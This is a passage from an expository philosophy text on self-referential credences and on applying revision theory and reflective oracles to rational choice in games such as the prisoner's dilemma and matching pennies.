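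If no single credence is stable, a set of them may be. The set {0, 1} is stable for Alice, since 0 supports 1 and 1 supports 0. Suppose she trades only when the trade is acceptable under every credence in the set. She then won't buy a promotion ticket at any positive price or sell one for less than £1, so she avoids the losses just described. She will still buy a pair of tickets, one for the promotion and one against it, for 90p, because the pair is worth £1 under either credence. But the set doesn't settle whether she should sign the lease, since she should sign under one credence and not under the other.

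Sets of credences are more helpful when the agent's belief matters only a little. In Nicolai and Stern's collection, Campbell-Moore describes a golfer who thinks there is a 1% chance that getting a hole-in-one depends on her credence in the way that Alice's promotion does. If it doesn't, she thinks she has a 50% chance of getting one. A credence below 0.5 supports 0.505, and a credence of 0.5 or more supports 0.495. No precise credence is stable, but the set {0.495, 0.505} is, and its two members lead to the same choice in nearly every practical decision.

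The chapter also repairs a gap in Campbell-Moore's thesis. Some cases have no stable set except the empty one. Her simplest example is a person who knows that she is always overconfident in a certain kind of situation, but also that a credence of 0 would be wrong. Suppose each positive credence supports half its value and 0 supports 1. Revising a non-empty stable set any number of times would leave it unchanged. But after n revisions, every member is above 0 and at most 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, and no number can satisfy that for every n.

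She solves this by letting a set include limits. A set is acceptable if it contains every credence that its members support, and if each member is either supported by some member or a limit of credences that are. The overconfident person can then adopt {0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, …}. No member supports 0, but the supported values come as close to it as we like. Campbell-Moore proves that every revision rule has at least one non-empty acceptable set. The drawback in this example is that the set includes 0, a credence that the person knows would be wrong.

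### Suspension and indeterminacy

One interpretation of Alice's state of mind being {0, 1} is that she has a definite attitude distinct from having either credence. Bowen (2021) defends a view of this kind in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*. She argues that an agent should respond to a probabilistic liar by suspending judgement, and that suspension is a determinate attitude, which she represents with imprecise credences. This gives a principled reason to relax the demand for a single coherent credence, whereas Caie keeps single credences and accepts that they are incoherent.

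Alice can sensibly suspend judgement, treating the question as open, preparing for both outcomes and declining to bet. But her boss still has to decide whether to promote her. If he promotes only people whose credence is below 1/2, and someone who suspends judgement has no such credence, Alice won't be promoted. If she can see that she has suspended judgement, she can work this out, which gives her reason to adopt a credence of 0. She would then be promoted, and the alternation would begin again.

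The boss could also promote anyone who either suspends judgement or has a credence below 1/2. If Alice then suspends judgement, she can see that she will be promoted and has reason to be certain of it. This is a revenge problem, a case that turns a proposed solution against itself. Bowen accepts that her account faces one and argues that the agent can respond with an indeterminate attitude. She treats both the original liar and the revenge problem as cases of indeterminacy, and defends pluralism about which attitude an agent should take towards such cases.

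Campbell-Moore's chapter interprets {0, 1} as indeterminate from the start. Alice's credence is definitely 0 or 1, but it is indefinite which, so she can't observe that she has some third attitude and reason from it. This works well for the threshold sentence, where nothing outside her mind has to settle the matter. It works less well for the promotion, because Alice either receives a letter or doesn't. If it is indefinite whether her credence is below 1/2, the rule no longer determines what the boss will do, and his decision will depend on something the story left out.

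A more radical response is that some sentences have no rational credence. Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* shows why someone might feel forced to accept this. It starts from the weak principle that the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is always 0. It would be strange to give any credence to a claim combined with the statement that it deserves none. Now let L be the sentence "The rational credence in L is 0".

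1. By the principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0.
2. The second half of that conjunction is equivalent to L, so the whole conjunction is too. The rational credence in L is therefore 0.
3. This is what L says, so we have proved L.
4. The rational credence in something we have proved isn't 0, which contradicts step 2.

Caie's paradox about introspection requires an agent that can tell perfectly whether its credence has reached 1/2. Schechter's paradox doesn't require this ability. Its only purely logical steps concern the word "and", so weakening the rules for "not" or "or", as Kripke does for truth, doesn't block it. Making the rational credence imprecise doesn't block it by itself either. If the rational credence in L is the set {0, 1}, then it isn't 0, so L is false, and an agent that can see this should give L a credence of 0.

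Schechter notes that followers of Kripke could restrict the principle to sentences that have a rational credence, and deny that L has one. But then a sentence we seem to understand would have no rational credence. We might accept this for L, which is only about its own rational credence. It is harder to accept for "Alice will get the promotion". Her colleagues can easily assign that sentence a credence, and Alice has to take some view of it before she signs the lease.

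## Do settled judgements tell an agent what to do in a game?

Players in a game respond to one another much as Alice's boss responded to her credence, because each tries to choose based on what the others will do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the subject's fundamental idea is that a player should take account of her opponents' deliberations, which in turn take account of hers.

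Suppose we define a rational action as the best reply to what a rational opponent does. In a game between Ann and Owen, we can't apply the definition to Ann without knowing what is rational for Owen, and that depends on what is rational for Ann. This makes "rational" a circular concept, as "true" is for Gupta and Belnap.

### A circular definition of rational choice

Chapuis (2003), in *An Application of Circular Definitions*, attributes several long-standing puzzles about rational choice, including the prisoner's dilemma, to the interdependence of decisions. He notes that game theorists have mostly responded by adding restrictions. Some assume that players occasionally make mistakes, and others assume that players don't fully know that the others are rational. He quotes Robert Aumann's remark that theories with mistakes "use irrationality to arrive at a strong form of rationality". Chapuis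 prefers an analysis that also works for players who never err, because it is more general and mistakes can always be added to the description of a particular game. Löwe describes the paper as a sketch of a general theory of rationality in games, based on revision.

Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, draws a similar analogy between truth and rationality but proposes a principle that rules out the circularity. Revision theory instead allows the circularity and provides a way to study its consequences.

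Bruni (2018), in *Course notes on finite games and rational choice*, works out a definition for two-player games without ties. In these games no two of a player's actions ever give her the same payoff against the same action by her opponent, so she always has exactly one best reply. For an action a of Ann's, the definition amounts to

a is rational =df for some action b of Owen's, b is rational and a is Ann's best reply to b.

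The definition for Owen's actions is the same with the roles exchanged. A hypothesis contains one action for each player, and the revision rule replaces both at once:

δ(a, b) = (Ann's best reply to b, Owen's best reply to a).

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only her own choice. Bruni proves that in games without ties, the revision rule leaves a pair of actions unchanged if and only if the pair is a Nash equilibrium. If the pair doesn't change, each action is the best reply to the other. At an equilibrium, each player is using her only best reply, so revision leaves the pair unchanged.

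### Three games

Ann and Owen are suspects whom the police question separately. The table gives the years in prison for Ann and then for Owen.

| | Owen confesses | Owen stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann confesses | 5, 5 | 3, 10 |
| Ann stays silent | 10, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Confessing saves Ann five years if Owen confesses and one year if he doesn't, so it strictly dominates silence, meaning it is better for her whatever Owen does. The same is true for Owen.

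Changing one cell of the payoff table, so that each player gets only two years if both stay silent, turns the game into a coordination game. Confessing is still the best reply to a confession, but silence is now the best reply to silence. Bruni uses these payoffs to show that a game can have more than one equilibrium. The next table shows what one revision does to each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis (Ann, Owen) | Revised in the prisoner's dilemma | Revised in the coordination game |
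|---|---|---|
| confess, confess | confess, confess | confess, confess |
| confess, silent | confess, confess | silent, confess |
| silent, confess | confess, confess | confess, silent |
| silent, silent | confess, confess | silent, silent |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players confess from stage 1 onwards whatever the starting hypothesis, so the verdict is categorical. In the coordination game, players who start with matching choices keep them, much as the truth-teller keeps its initial value. Players who start with different choices swap them forever, because each switches to the action the other is abandoning.

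The third game is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if the coins match, and Owen wins if they differ.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | heads | heads | tails | tails | heads |
| Owen | heads | tails | tails | heads | heads |

Revision cycles through all four possible outcomes, so it never settles, wherever it starts. Löwe's pair of sentences "The next sentence is false" and "The previous sentence is true" behaves the same way. The second sentence copies the first's truth value and the first reverses the second's, just as Ann copies Owen's coin and Owen does the opposite of hers.

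The endless swapping in the coordination game happens only when both players revise at once. If only Ann revises from a mismatched pair, she matches Owen's choice and the process stops. In matching pennies, the process continues even if the players take turns, because whoever is losing always has a reason to switch.

Bruni concludes from a theorem about monotone operators that every game without ties has an equilibrium in definite actions, but matching pennies is a counterexample. The theorem guarantees only that some set of actions is a fixed point, and the set need not contain exactly one action for each player. In matching pennies, the only fixed points are the empty set and the set of all four actions.

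### Dominance and caution

A strictly dominated action is never a best reply, so revision excludes it from stage 1 onwards. Each player then replies only to the remaining actions, so at stage 2 revision also excludes any action that is dominated once the first ones are removed. If repeating this leaves one action for each player, revision reaches that pair from every starting hypothesis. Since a game with finitely many actions has finitely many hypotheses, Gupta's calculus for finite definitions is enough to prove such verdicts.

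Revision can also exclude a sensible action that isn't dominated. Suppose Owen will arrive at either the station or the airport. Ann gets 3 if she waits in the right place, 0 if she waits in the wrong one, and 2 if she stays at home. Staying at home is never her best reply to a definite choice by Owen, so it is categorically not rational under Bruni's definition. But if she thinks the two places are equally likely, waiting at either has an expected payoff of 1.5, which is less than the 2 she gets at home. The definition goes wrong here because each hypothesis specifies exactly what Owen will do, so none can represent Ann's uncertainty.

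### What happens when there are ties

The definition also fails if a player has two equally good replies. Bruni gives the following game, with Ann's payoff first.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| a₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |

Both (a₁, b₂) and (a₁, b₃) are equilibria. But if we start from (a₁, b₂), Owen has no strict best reply to a₁, because b₂ and b₃ both give him 2. The revised set therefore contains only a₁. The next revision leaves the set empty, because Ann has no action of Owen's to reply to. An agent using this definition would conclude that no action is rational, even though a₁ and b₂ are good choices.

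*A rational way of playing* (Bruni and Sillari, 2018) extends to games with ties a definition that Gupta proposed for games in which every player always has a strict best reply. It draws on trembling-hand perfection, a stricter kind of equilibrium that remains reasonable if each player might choose any action by mistake with a very small probability. If Ann might play a₂ by mistake, Owen should prefer b₂ to b₃, because against a₂ b₂ gives him a payoff of 1 and b₃ gives him 0. So (a₁, b₂) is trembling-hand perfect and (a₁, b₃) isn't.

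Bruni and Sillari prove that in two-player games, trembling-hand perfect equilibria correspond exactly to a property definable in revision theory. By a standard theorem, an equilibrium of a two-player game is trembling-hand perfect if and only if neither player's strategy is weakly dominated, meaning that no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. In Owen's case, action b₂ weakly dominates b₃.

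Bruni and Sillari cover all games by representing players' expectations with lexicographic choice, in which a player uses less important considerations only to break ties. Owen could first compare his actions against a₁, which he expects, and then break the tie between b₂ and b₃ by comparing them against a₂. This partly vindicates the approach Chapuis criticised. Revision doesn't need mistakes when every best reply is strict, but when there are ties, players have to consider actions they don't expect.

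### The least fixed point

In Kripke's method, "rational" starts out undefined for every action, and the agent evaluates Bruni's definition using the strong Kleene rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, silence is never a best reply, so the agent immediately judges that it isn't rational. Confessing is the best reply to both of the other player's actions, so it is rational for Ann if either confessing or silence is rational for Owen. Since silence isn't rational, confessing is rational for Ann only if it is rational for Owen, and vice versa. Whether confessing is rational therefore stays undefined for both players, just as truth stays undefined for two sentences that each say only that the other is true.

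At the least fixed point, the agent can therefore reject dominated actions, but it never judges any action rational, because it would first have to judge one of the opponent's actions rational and it has no such judgement to start from.

The agent can get further by assuming that each player has exactly one rational action. If it uses supervaluation over the hypotheses that satisfy this assumption, confessing is rational at the first stage, because revising any of those hypotheses gives that result. Maximally consistent supervaluation settled the three-sentence loop in the same way. The assumption doesn't help in the coordination game or matching pennies, where revision makes each action rational on some hypotheses and not on others.

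### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) treats the players as computer programs to get a probabilistic fixed point. Suppose that both players in matching pennies are deterministic programs that have access to each other's code and predict each other correctly. Whatever the outcome, the losing program should have predicted it and chosen differently. If each program runs the other to predict its move, neither ever finishes. An oracle that decides which ordinary programs halt doesn't help, because it can't in general predict programs that consult the oracle.

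A reflective oracle O answers questions about programs that may consult O. A query (M, p) asks whether program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, where M always outputs 0 or 1 and p is a rational number. The oracle must meet two conditions:

- if M outputs 1 with probability above p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty;
- if M outputs 1 with probability below p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

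If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer randomly, with any probability for each answer. A program can therefore estimate another program's probability to any accuracy by querying the oracle at different thresholds, but the answer is unreliable when the threshold equals that probability.

The liar becomes a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and vice versa. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that every reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability exactly 1/2.

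The oracle's random answers needn't be evenly split. A program might ask the same question about itself twice and output 1 only if both answers are 0. Separate calls to the oracle are independent, so if the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². The two conditions require this to equal 1/2, so x is about 0.29.

These programs resemble threshold sentences. But a reflective agent's threshold sentences are all false, whereas the liar program outputs 1 half the time, so someone who expects this is correct.

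Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist, using a fixed-point argument like the earlier one from Kakutani's theorem. They also show how to find the oracle's answers by solving a game, provided that the queries form a finite set and refer only to one another, and that each program makes a limited number of calls to the oracle. Each query (M, p) has a main player. If she answers 0, her payoff is p. If she answers 1, her expected payoff is the probability that M outputs 1, so she answers as the oracle should. Extra players imitate the main players' probabilities to represent repeated, independent calls. With n queries and at most B calls per program, the game has n × (2B + 1) players, so the liar program needs three.

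### From oracles to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues measure utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the oracle answers 1 and action 0 if it answers 0. For example, suppose action 0 pays $20, with utility 1, and action 1 pays $15, with utility 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions are equally good, either answer is acceptable.

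The expected utilities can depend on other agents that consult the same oracle. In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads. If Owen plays heads with probability q, the formula for Ann's program simplifies to q, so she in effect asks the oracle whether Owen is more likely to play heads than tails. Owen asks whether Ann is more likely to play tails. If either player favoured one side, the oracle's answers would contradict each other, so both must play heads with probability 1/2.

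Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions for the queries the agents use. These equilibria may be mixed, meaning that players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. The table compares what the three approaches give in each game.

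| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | both confess | depends on the start, and may never settle | never settles |
| Strong Kleene least fixed point | silence not rational, confessing undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Reflective oracle | both confess | each confesses with probability 0, 1/6 or 1 | each plays heads with probability 1/2 |

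In the coordination game, if Owen confesses with probability q, Ann can expect 3 + 2q years in prison for confessing and 2 + 8q for staying silent, so both actions are equally good for her when q = 1/6.

### When does a stable choice give a reason to act?

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann has a reason to confess no matter what she believes about Owen, and the categorical verdict reflects this. The verdict doesn't mean the outcome is good for them as a pair, since each would serve a year less if both stayed silent.

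A categorical verdict gives a weaker reason to act when revision takes more than one step to reach it. Suppose Ann gets two years if both stay silent, as in the coordination game, but Owen still gets four. Confessing dominates for Owen only, so revision settles on his confession at stage 1 and on hers at stage 2. Ann has a reason to confess only if she thinks there is more than a 1/6 chance that Owen will. The verdict is still categorical, but it now relies on her trusting him to act rationally.

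In the coordination game, revision doesn't determine which equilibrium Ann should aim for. Bruni observes that both players do better if both stay silent, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't rank equilibria. Silence is also risky, because Ann gets ten years if Owen confesses. She should stay silent only if she is more than 5/6 sure that he will stay silent too. A promise or an established convention could make her that confident, but a starting hypothesis can't, because it is only a guess. An agent considering the truth-teller has no comparable evidence to look for.

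A shared reflective oracle can serve as a convention, because it leads both players to the same equilibrium. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) acknowledges that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. If Ann's oracle leads her to stay silent and Owen's leads him to confess, Ann gets ten years even though each may have chosen correctly by their own oracle.

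The mixed equilibrium in matching pennies gives Ann even less guidance. If Owen plays heads with probability 1/2, she wins half the time whatever she does, so she has no reason to choose at random. She needs to randomise only if Owen might detect a pattern in her play and exploit it. If she has evidence that he favours heads, she should play heads every time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* makes the same point about rock, paper, scissors, where a player who has often seen her opponent choose rock might naturally choose paper. It adds that players who learn in this way eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, provided the strategies they consider possible include the ones their opponents use.
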